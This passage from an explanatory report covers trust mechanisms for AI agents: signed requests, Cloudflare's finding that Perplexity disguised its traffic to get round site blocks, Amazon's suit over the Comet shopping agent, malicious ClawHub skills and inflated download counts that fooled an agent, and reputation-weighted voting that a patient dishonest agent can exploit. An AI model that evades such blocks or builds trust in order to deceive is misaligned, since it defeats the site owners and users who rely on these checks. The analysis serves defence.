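| Did anyone alter the request on the way? | Only for the parts that the agent signed |
| Is the request recent? | Yes, if the site checks the expiry time and the nonce |
| Which user is the agent working for? | No |
| Did the user approve this purchase? | No |
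| Which model or code is running? | No |
| Will the agent behave well? | No |

Suppose the small publisher's agent runs on a hosted service with 10,000 customers and orders paper from an online shop. If every agent on the service signs with the same key, the shop can tell that the request came from the service but not which customer sent it. If one customer's agent places fraudulent orders, the shop must either identify that customer some other way or refuse all 10,000. The shop therefore depends on the service to police its own customers.

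A site also learns little from the signature of an operator it has never heard of. A domain costs a few dollars, and anyone who owns one can publish a key, so a fraudster can send valid signatures under as many names as they buy. Douceur's result therefore still applies. Web Bot Auth makes it harder to impersonate an operator on an allow-list, but somebody still has to decide which domains belong on it.

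Companies began to use the method before it was a standard. The *Web Bot Auth directory* from Lumar, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, that Amazon's cloud service for agents signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures. It also says that the IETF working group adopted a first draft in September 2026. An earlier version, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, carried a notice that it had no formal standing in the standards process.

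### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get round websites' blocks. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, says the investigation began when customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content. These customers had banned Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

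To test this, the Cloudflare team bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and outsiders had no obvious way to discover. They banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared programs. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, it gave detailed information about their content.

Corral and colleagues report that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, it received requests labelled as Chrome on a Mac. These came from outside Perplexity's published address ranges, and their addresses and networks kept changing. Cloudflare put this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became less specific.

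The team ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose program read robots.txt and stopped. When the team removed the ban from the file and showed a block page instead, the program stopped again. They saw no further attempts under other names.

Perplexity replied that a user's assistant is not a crawler. Its *Agents or Bots* (2025) contrasts AI assistants with the early web's bots, which indexed sites or collected data under rules that site owners set. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity said that its assistant visits a site when it needs information to answer a user's question, and that Cloudflare could not tell such assistants from real threats.

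Perplexity also disputed the numbers, saying that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that provides remote browsers for AI agents. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* quotes Perplexity's claim that it made fewer than 45,000 BrowserBase requests a day, which would be at most 1.5 per cent of the disguised traffic.

The objection to the numbers may be right, because Cloudflare attributed the traffic using machine learning and network patterns, and outsiders cannot check the result. But the test on the new domains does not depend on those numbers. Perplexity described pages on these domains even though they had blocked it, so some program must have fetched the pages on its behalf, possibly through BrowserBase.

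The test is weaker evidence of bulk crawling. Cloudflare's staff had asked Perplexity about each domain, so the visits may have been what Perplexity described, an assistant looking something up for a user. However, Perplexity already had a declared program for such visits, and the sites had blocked it by name. Being an assistant rather than a crawler could justify ignoring a ban on crawlers, but it does not explain the need to pose as Chrome.

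Signatures would have settled only part of the dispute. Perplexity could have proved that it sent the signed requests, but not that unsigned ones came from someone else.

Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added detection of Perplexity's disguised traffic to its rule for blocking AI crawlers, which free customers can also use. The delisting affected only the requests Perplexity made under its own name. The disguised requests had never benefited from the listing, so Cloudflare had to detect them by their behaviour. Delisting can still deter a company that values its place on the list, but a company that has already been removed has less reason to identify itself.

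### Amazon's lawsuit over a shopping agent

Three months later, Amazon sued Perplexity over the AI agent in its browser, Comet. The browser runs on the user's computer, and its Assistant can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so a check of network addresses would not catch the agent.

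Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon complained that it could not tell the activity of Perplexity's Comet from a person's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says Amazon had refused permission to Perplexity's AI products before Comet's release. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Comet Assistant.

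The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". About a week later, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

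On 4 August, the appeals court threw out the injunction. The federal law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminals merely for using an AI browser.

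The ruling covers only one design, in which the user's computer contacts the shop. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop directly from its operator's servers. The judges also said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

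Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026).

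Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling might not protect the mobile version if it contacts Amazon in a different way.

The August ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents. Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on the evening before it filed the amended complaint. It said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see users' passwords. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The block shows that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself, but it does not show how many such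 agents the site misses.

### How allow-lists fail

If a site checks only names, any program can claim the privileges of a listed bot, and the listed company may get the blame for what the impostor does. With signatures, the impostor needs the bot's private key, but keys can leak, as about 1.5 million did on Moltbook. Castle advises sites to keep copies of operators' public keys, and a site with an old copy could keep accepting signatures made with a stolen key after the operator has withdrawn it.

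An agent can also turn harmful while its listing and signature stay valid. After a prompt injection or a switch to a worse model, the operator's software still signs the agent's requests. The site can reduce the damage by limiting what listed agents may do, for example by letting them fill a basket but asking the user to confirm the payment.

Entries also go out of date. A cloud company may give a listed IP address to a different customer, or a listed operator may close and let its domain lapse. Whoever buys the domain can publish a new key there and take over the listing, much as someone who buys an agent's token in ERC-8004 also gets the agent's ratings. Making listings expire would limit this problem, but the list's keeper would have to repeat every check.

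An allow-list's keeper may have commercial interests of its own. Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified, sells filtering to websites, and employs one of the draft standard's two authors. It also offers Browser Rendering, a remote browser for agents that competes with BrowserBase. A competitor of Browser Rendering may therefore need Cloudflare's approval for its customers' agents to reach many sites. Agent Community, which has an interest in the matter because it promotes its own "Department of Machine Verification", argues that Cloudflare's version of Web Bot Auth makes the company the arbiter of agent traffic and strengthens its business. This argument shows that Cloudflare has a conflict of interest, but not that it has abused its position.

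Amazon has a more direct interest in blocking agents. Perplexity claims that Amazon objects to Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shop. Its security concerns may also be genuine, but a shop has a reason to refuse even a harmless agent that ignores its advertising.

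Small newcomers face the cold-start problem again. Signatures help them because an operator that rents shared IP addresses can now prove which requests are its own. The signing software is free, and Cloudflare promises faster approval to bots that sign correctly. But the operator still needs a domain and the approval of each list's keeper. Customers complain when a keeper admits a bad bot but rarely notice when it rejects a good one, so keepers have an incentive to be too strict. When millions of sites use the same list, one rejection excludes the newcomer from all of them.

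### How many agents identify themselves?

Arkose Labs says that fewer than 3 per cent of personal agents identify themselves. The company sells bot detection, so a low figure helps its sales, and there is no established independent figure to compare it with.

The share of agents that identify themselves is also hard to measure, because it requires counting the agents that hide, and the best-disguised ones look like people. Missing hidden agents makes the share seem too high, while mistaking people for agents makes it seem too low. Any estimate therefore depends on how accurate the detection method is, and a vendor may not want to publish its method.

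By contrast, if Cloudflare's figures for Perplexity are correct, the company declared between 77 and 89 per cent of the requests in the comparison. The share was even higher if Cloudflare misattributed the BrowserBase traffic. But these requests come from one large company with a reputation to protect. A user who runs an agent at home has much less reason to declare it and may not know how.

### Open access or admission control?

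Amazon defends admission control by comparing shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A site pays to serve its visitors, and fraud on its customers' accounts is harder to deal with if it cannot tell a customer from a program. Many site owners evidently want more control over automated visitors, since Corral and colleagues report that more than 2.5 million websites had used Cloudflare's tools to refuse AI training altogether. That is weaker evidence about shopping agents, because a shop might refuse to supply training data but welcome an agent that places orders.

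Supporters of open access reply that customers should be free to choose the software they browse with. If a shop can refuse any agent, it can refuse those that compare its prices with a competitor's. Several organisations took Perplexity's side on appeal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), and the Knight First Amendment Institute joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The first brief stressed that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's, and the judges found this consistent with both companies' accounts.

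Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses both positions in comments on McCarthy's article. If every site could enforce its own contractual barriers, people would risk legal trouble whenever they failed to check a site's terms before visiting. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and operators need some power to exclude visitors so they can fend off attacks. Goldman expects operators to claim more of that power than they need, and he sees no easy answer.

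The two sides disagree more about what a site may do once an agent identifies itself than about whether agents should identify themselves. Perplexity's declared program sent its name in millions of requests a day, but if the Assistant had identified itself to Amazon, it would have lost access. Rules that require agents to identify themselves, but let sites refuse every agent that does, will mostly block the agents of honest operators.

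Sites could instead offer signed agents privileges that unsigned ones do not get, such as a higher limit on requests or permission to place orders in a customer's account. An operator that hid its agents' identity would lose these privileges, and the site could withdraw them if an operator's signed agents misbehaved. This would not help a shop that wants no agents at all, which would still need to detect the ones that pass as people.

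## Block-lists in email and in a store of agent add-ons

Websites often use allow-lists for automated visitors, but email has relied largely on block-lists since the late 1990s. Anyone can set up a mail server and write to anyone else, so a receiving server constantly gets mail from unfamiliar servers. It checks them against shared lists of servers that have sent spam, so it doesn't have to assess each one unaided.

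### How a lookup works

The main email block-lists contain IP addresses, because a sender can put any name in the "From" line but cannot easily fake the IP address.

Most of these lists use the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into addresses. A lookup has five steps:

1. A server at the address 192.0.2.99 connects and offers a message.
2. The receiving server reverses the four numbers and adds the list's own domain, which gives a name such as 99.2.0.192.blocklist.example.
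3. It looks up this name in DNS.
4. If the address is not on the list, DNS replies that the name does not exist. If it is, the reply is a code in the form of an address, such as 127.0.0.2, and the last number can indicate the reason.
5. The receiving server applies its own policy. It may refuse the message, put it in the spam folder, or treat the listing as one warning sign among several.

List operators find spammers partly through complaints and partly through *spam traps*, email addresses that belong to nobody and should receive no mail. Some lists also include whole ranges of home IP addresses, whether or not they have sent spam, because their operators believe no mail server should run there. An IP address usually comes off a list after a period without new spam, or when its owner has fixed the problem and asks for removal.

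The fair measure of a block-list's coverage is the share of spam that comes from addresses already listed when the message arrives. Many addresses are listed only after their spam has gone out, so counting them overstates coverage. Receivers have trouble counting false listings because they cannot check whether a message they refused was legitimate. An honest sender does get an error message, so they know that something is wrong.

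### Inheriting a neighbour's record

Suppose the small publisher sends its invoices through a hosting company's mail server, which 2,000 other customers also use. One of them sends spam, and a block-list operator adds the server's address to its list. The publisher's invoices now bounce. The publisher has done nothing wrong and cannot fix the cause, because only the hosting company can remove the spammer.

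Agents that fetch web pages have the same problem when they run on shared cloud addresses. CircleID's *IP Reputation for AI Teams* describes how an agent that worked well starts to get errors even though nobody has changed its code. The early signs are more CAPTCHAs and refusals. Some sites return incomplete or altered data instead of an error, which is worse, because the agent may pass the data on as correct. The article, by an employee of the IP address marketplace IPXO, recommends that companies get their own addresses. It gives no data on how often this happens.

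Senders with a bad record often *rotate*, spreading their traffic over many addresses and replacing those that get listed. List operators can respond by listing the whole range. If a spammer has used 10 addresses in a block of 256, listing the block stops the spammer from moving to another address in it, but also bars anyone using the other 246. Honest agents gain little from rotating. According to CircleID, frequent changes of address look like automation to modern detection systems, and an agent that rotates through a shared pool will use more addresses with a bad history.

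### When blocking deters

Blocking an identity hurts an abuser only as much as the identity was worth. Suppose an identity costs *c*, each abuse earns *b*, and the list adds the identity after *n* abuses. The abuser's profit per identity is

*nb* − *c*.

Suppose an identity costs $1, each abuse earns $0.10, and an identity is block-listed after 50 abuses. The abuser makes $5, nets $4, then buys another identity and repeats the process. Blocking deters this abuser only if an identity costs more than $5 or is block-listed before its tenth abuse.

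Faster listing reduces the abuser's profit but doesn't eliminate it unless identities are listed by the time the abuser breaks even. If each identity is listed after 25 abuses instead of 50, the abuser still makes $1.50 per identity and may buy more identities to make up the difference.

Sharing block-lists makes abuse less profitable. If ten sites each keep their own list and each needs 50 abuses to notice, an abuser can use one identity for 500 abuses and make a profit of $49. With a shared list that counts reports from all ten, the profit falls back to $4. But any mistake in a shared list is also copied to all ten sites.

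The formula assumes that a listed identity is permanently worthless. If entries expire after a month, the abuser can wait and use the identity again, and the second round earns the full $5 because the dollar is already spent. Permanent entries would prevent this, but addresses pass to new customers, who would inherit the listing.

Raising *c* makes honest newcomers pay more too, a drawback Friedman and Resnick identified in their work on cheap pseudonyms. A refundable deposit of more than $5 would deter the same abuser and cost honest participants little, provided they have the money and the list has few errors.

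### Who pays for the mistakes

| | Block-list | Allow-list |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown party | Gets in | Stays out or has limited access |
| Typical mistake | Admits a bad party that nobody has reported yet | Excludes a good party that nobody has approved yet |
| Who bears it | The people it harms | The newcomer, and customers who would have liked it |
| Less common mistake | Bars an honest party | Admits a bad party |
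| Who bears that | The barred party, which usually notices and can appeal | Users, who may be less careful because of the listing |

Whether a block-list or an allow-list is better depends on how much a bad stranger can cost. If an honest email from a stranger is worth 10 cents to the recipient and a spam message wastes a cent's worth of time, accepting unknown senders is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 91 per cent of their messages are spam. If an honest add-on is worth $10 and a malicious one steals $1,000, installing unknown add-ons is worthwhile only when fewer than about 1 in 100 are malicious.

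In early 2026, the main store for such add-ons far exceeded that level, and it admitted almost anyone.

### A store that sorted by popularity

ClawHub is the public store for OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a help page from early February, describes the store as "open by default". Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. A skill runs with the agent's access, which may include its owner's files, passwords and email.

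Users had little information to help them choose a skill. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined all 65,175 skills listed on 22 June and found that 77.9 per cent had neither a star nor a comment. The number of downloads was almost the only public sign of quality, and it also affected a skill's search ranking.

In late January, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, showed that a skill's download count could be inflated. He published a skill with a harmless backdoor and raised its count to over 4,000, which put it at the top of the store's chart. The store did not check for repeat downloads by the same person. Developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before he ended the experiment. O'Reilly told The Stack that users "assume popularity equals safety" (*A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*). 404 Media also covered the experiment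 in *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

The store then limited how often one visitor could add to the count, but in March the security company Silverfort found a way round the limits. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the developers had left the public able to call an internal function that raised the count. The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and requested more than 20,000 downloads, and the skill led its category within minutes. Over the next six days, they recorded about 3,900 executions of it in more than 50 cities. It collected only user names and network names. They reported the flaw on 16 March, and the OpenClaw team fixed it in under 24 hours.

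The 3,900 executions may represent fewer than 3,900 victims, because an agent can run the same skill many times. Silverfort did not publish a comparable skill without an inflated download count, so it is unclear how many users would have found this one without the inflation. A new skill with no downloads would probably have attracted far fewer users.

Agents can fall for the same trick. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find the best skill for email and calendar tasks, the agent chose the planted one and cited its high score, which combines how well a skill's text matches the request with its number of downloads. This was a single reported trial, but the result fits how the search works. Here a false download count led an agent to choose software that then ran on its owner's computer, whereas inflated votes on Moltbook could at most put a post in front of other agents.

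### Counting the malicious skills

Criminals were already using the store. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then available, which Koi researcher Oren Yomtov carried out with help from his own OpenClaw agent. They found 341 malicious skills (11.9 per cent), 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own software. Their professional-looking instructions told users they had to install another program, which stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency.

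Other counts differ.

| Source | Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 341 of 2,857 skills malicious (11.9%) |
| Bitdefender | Early February | About 17% of the skills it analysed |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | At least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 malicious, in a store of over 10,700 (7.7%) |
| ClawHub's own automated review | 31 May | 206 of 67,453 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |

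The Bitdefender figure comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Antiy figure comes from *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which also reports that one account had published 677 of the 1,184 skills. The last row comes from *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA.

Antiy's 1,184 is hard to reconcile with the lower total that Koi published eleven days later. The two companies may have counted different things, such as skills that the store had already removed. The fall from 11.9 to 0.3 per cent is only partly due to removals. The store had also grown more than twentyfold, and the 0.3 per cent figure comes from an automated verdict that no human confirmed.

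### Why removal did not deter

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that the attackers needed only time to prepare a skill for each attempt. The rule that an account must be a week old did little to stop them, since twelve accounts can all reach that age in the same week.

The attackers did have one real expense, the program that stole data from Macs. Koi identified it as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Across 335 skills, the higher price is about $3 per skill for a month. The campaign makes money if the average skill brings in more than that before the store removes it. A single stolen cryptocurrency wallet could cover the whole rental, so to make the campaign unprofitable, the store would have to stop nearly every malicious skill before its first victim.

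Removing one skill at a time achieved very little. *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, by Snyk, another security company, describes a skill named "clawhub" that posed as the store's official software. It had 7,743 downloads when Snyk identified it on 2 February. The store removed it the next day, but later that day Snyk found a renamed version, "clawdhub1", which had nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning. Snyk lists only one ClawHub account for the two skills, so the attacker may not have needed a new account.

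Many of the skills on Koi's list have names like "auto-updater" followed by five random characters. There were 28 fake updaters, so removing one would leave the others in the store. Banning the account behind them would work better, but the attacker could publish more once a new account was a week old.

### What the scanners caught

In early February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, would scan every skill. The store computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and checks whether VirusTotal already has a record of it. If not, a language model at VirusTotal reads the whole package and summarises what the skill does. This step is needed because changing one character in a file changes its fingerprint, so a block-list of fingerprints alone would be as easy to escape as a block-list of free accounts.

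The store approves skills with a benign result, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills every day in case a harmless one has changed. OpenClaw said that the scans would miss some attacks, especially those written as ordinary instructions to the agent, and that it expected false alarms. It also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser.

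Nobody has published the share of malicious skills that the scanners stopped. Xiong and Zhang provide the closest evidence, comparing three of the store's scanners with human judgement. They drew 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose files they could match exactly to the scanned version. Two annotators with software security experience labelled the skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements.

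| Scanner | Share of problem skills it flagged | Share of acceptable skills it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% |
| Static analysis (a search for risky patterns in code and text) | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| Any of the three | About 65% | About 31% |

The last row follows from their other figures. Adding two scanners to the language model increases the share of problem skills it catches by only about four percentage points, but raises false alarms from about a fifth of acceptable skills to almost a third.

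These rates cover more than malware, because the annotators flagged any skill with a definite concern that a human should look at, for example about privacy or money. The pool also includes only skills still in the store in June, so it leaves out malware the store had already removed. The scanners may well do better on outright malware than on these cases.

Flagging a skill also rarely removed it from the store. In the June data, the language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, and under the February rules a suspicious skill stays available with a warning. Warnings are easy to ignore when they appear on more than a third of skills. O'Reilly describes the same effect with OpenClaw's permission requests, which users approve without reading after the first few.

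The scanners usually flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal and static analysis with SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the skills that at least one of them flagged, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 72.8 per cent of the skills that the store's final review called malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8 per cent. The final review takes VirusTotal's result into account, so the 72.8 per cent figure does not measure the share of malicious skills that VirusTotal catches.

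Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. One of their examples also shows why a flag is hard to interpret. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling a Roku television device, and the store marked it as suspicious. The skill was genuine, but it accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without properly explaining this or clearly limiting who could send them. The flag pointed to a real weakness, but it would be wrong to treat the publisher as an attacker.

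### What got past them

Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that the store had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for traders and used the same kind of fake required program as the campaign Koi had exposed, but with new servers. A third hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

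The other two skills caused harm through ordinary instructions rather than the harmful code that a virus scanner looks for. One gave financial advice and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without changing the skill. The second had agents pool their money in its operator's account to launch a cryptocurrency token, which let the operator buy first at the lowest price.

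After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 does not state how many skills it examined, so its findings can't be used to estimate how many others remained. Unit 42's parent company, Koi and Snyk all sell protection against such skills, and Silverfort offers a plugin that scans them. Most of the public evidence on ClawHub therefore comes from companies that benefit when people are alarmed. Their individual cases are still easy to verify, because the companies name the skills or publish fingerprints of the files.

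### Reports as a weapon

Users can spot misconduct that scanners miss, and ClawHub lets them report it. According to its February help page, the store automatically hid any skill with more than three reports from different users. Each user could have up to 20 active reports at a time, and moderators could restore a skill or ban people who abused the system.

Under these rules, four accounts could hide a competitor's skill until a moderator looked at it, and could keep 20 skills hidden at once. Hiding all 2,857 skills that Koi audited would have taken 572 accounts, which is few for anyone who can register them in bulk. None of the coverage of ClawHub's troubles mentions such an attack, but a seller whose rival ranks higher has an obvious motive.

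OpenClaw's later rules, *Moderation and Account Safety*, don't specify how many reports hide a skill. Reports should include specific evidence, people who abuse reporting can lose their accounts, and banned publishers can appeal. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for attackers to aim for, but they can find it by trial and error.

### A shared registry of dangerous agents

ClawHub's decisions apply only in ClawHub, so a publisher it bans can go on selling elsewhere, just as an email spammer could move from one victim to the next before servers shared block-lists. Several developers want a shared list for agents. *ERC-8259*, a draft on an Ethereum developers' forum, proposes one that programs on the blockchain could check before dealing with an agent.

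Each agent would have a reputation between 0 and 1,000. Reporters could also submit signed threat signals about it, on a scale from 0 (harmless) through 3 (an attempted exploit) to 4 (confirmed malicious). The draft suggests these rules:

| Agent's record | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reputation above 700 and threat level 0 or 1 | Allow |
| Reputation from 300 to 700 | Restrict |
| Reputation below 300, or threat level 3 or 4 | Reject |

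The rules have gaps and overlaps. An agent with a reputation of 800 and a threat level of 2 matches no row, and one with a reputation of 500 and a threat level of 3 matches two. The draft also doesn't specify how to combine several reports about the same agent.

If one report is enough to set the level, a rival can get an agent with a perfect reputation barred everywhere at once by falsely reporting an attempted exploit. The draft lists false reporting as one of the main attacks on the system and mentions three possible safeguards: requiring several signers for important changes, confiscating the deposits of those who misbehave, and limiting how fast a record can change. The rate limit would protect the agent's score but might not stop the agent from being barred. At 50 points a day, the score would take 15 days to fall from 1,000 to below 300, but a level of 3 leads to rejection whatever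 the score.

Requiring several signers for each block-list entry does not stop a Sybil attack unless somebody chooses who may sign, and the block-list would then depend on an allow-list of signers.

A deposit deters false reports only if a false reporter expects to lose more than they gain. Suppose that getting a rival blocked for two days brings a seller $100 in extra business, and that false reporters lose their deposit half the time. The deposit must then exceed $200 to deter the seller, but honest reporters have to put down the same amount. If the judges wrongly reject 5 per cent of honest reports, each report costs an honest user about $10 on average and usually earns nothing. Many honest users would not report, and the registry would lose the reports it needs most. Paying a reward for confirmed reports could offset this cost, but it would also give reporters a reason to exaggerate.

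In the forum discussion, a developer from Agent Health Monitor, a service that scores about 20,000 agent accounts, objected to treating a thin record as a bad one. He proposed publishing a confidence level with each score, much as Cairn does. He also suggested that named organisations issue scores by published methods, so others can repeat the calculation. This would make a false report easier to expose, but it would favour established raters such as his own company.

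The draft is at an early stage. Its author is building a security product, Sigui, on the same idea and has recorded more than 380 threat signals on a test network, where nobody's income depends on them. The proposed interface has a function for submitting a threat but none for withdrawing or contesting one, so a falsely accused agent would have no standard way to clear its name. A guilty agent could register again unless registration required a large enough deposit.

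Shared lists are safest when others can check the reports. If someone reports that a particular version of a skill steals passwords, anyone can examine the same files to confirm it. A report that an agent took $40 and delivered a useless translation is much harder to check, because outsiders may have only the word of the two parties, one of which could be a competitor. A registry could block an agent as soon as a second examiner confirms a report of the first kind, but let reports of the second kind only lower the amount that others risk on it.

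## Teams of agents that weight each other's votes by past accuracy

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an agent did a job badly, because they never saw the alternatives. When all the members of a team answer the same question, the team can compare their answers directly and record whose were good.

Such teams usually work by *multi-agent debate*. Each agent first answers the question alone. The agents then read and criticise each other's answers, and may revise their own, for one or more rounds. At the end, the team combines the answers, typically by majority vote.

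Most of the benefit of using a team seems to come from the vote, not the debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested teams of five copies of the same small model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent accuracy, a vote without debate 76.9 per cent, and the best of nine debate settings 73.8 per cent. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 per cent. Accuracy fell with more rounds of debate in five of six comparisons.

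Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent adds the answers it sees to its own evidence, as if counting votes. Popular answers then gain support whether or not they are right, and an agent's confidence in the correct answer stays the same on average. The model does not account for an agent's ability to recognise a good argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory in which debate can beat the vote under certain conditions. In both cases the team still has to combine the final answers, so the weight of each member's vote matters.

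### A reliable member against two weak ones

When members answer a yes-or-no question and err independently, the best weight for a member that is right with probability *x* is proportional to ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), according to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025). A member that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

The small publisher asks three agents whether its translated contract allows early cancellation. Agent A has been right 90 per cent of the time, and B and C 60 per cent each. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If A answers yes and the others no, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds that A is right are 4 to 1, so the weighted vote picks the more likely answer. Over many questions, the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time, and a plain majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time.

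Now suppose A's owner wants the publisher to miss its chance to cancel. A first answers 100 easy questions honestly and correctly, which gives it a Beta score of 0.99 and a weight of 4.62, more than eleven members like B combined. A then lies about the contract and wins the vote. Even if the publisher learned the truth after every vote and updated the score, A could lie and win 44 votes in a row before B and C outvoted it.

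The publisher could instead use the score itself as the weight. B and C would then outvote the dishonest A by 1.2 to 0.99, but they would also outvote an honest A with a score of 0.9. The team cannot tell the two cases apart from the record alone, so it also has to look at what A is saying now.

### MiniRep: a record and a check

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, designed a voting system that does both. It has three steps:

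1. Before the vote, MiniRep rates each answer from 0 to 1. The rating depends partly on agreement among the agents, but mostly on a small language model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. Another small network looks for manipulation, such as instructions aimed at the other agents or false claims of consensus.
2. MiniRep multiplies each agent's historical weight by exp(3(*q* − *m*) − 8*r*), where *q* is the answer's rating, *m* the median rating and *r* a measure of risk. An answer that it blocks as suspicious keeps practically no weight. MiniRep also limits the influence of agents that run on the same model, so three equally weighted copies count as 1.11 agents. It then selects seven of the ten agents to vote.
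3. After the vote, it updates the records.

An agent with *n* earlier answers and a long-term quality of *Q* gets a new long-term quality of

((12 + *n*)*Q* + *q*) / (13 + *n*),

starting from 0.30. This is Jøsang's general formula with a base rate of 0.3 and a *C* of 12. MiniRep also keeps a short-term quality, which moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse rating but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one. After 30 answers rated 0.9, an agent has a long-term quality of 0.73 and a short-term quality of 0.85. Three answers rated 0.3 then lower these to 0.70 and 0.49. The historical weight falls when recent answers are worse than the long-term record, and it falls steeply for at least three tasks after MiniRep flags an answer.

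These records measure how the small model and the other agents evaluated an agent's past work. They do not measure true accuracy, because MiniRep has no access to the correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks. They adapted five from research on reputation systems and two from software testing, where engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them.

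| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All submit the same random wrong answer |
| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer likely to do most damage |
| Diverse collusion | Submit different proposals that support the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Answer honestly for 30 tasks, then attack on every task |
| Adaptive | Answer honestly for 30 tasks, then attack with only some of their number |
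| Arithmetic operator | Change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an honest answer |

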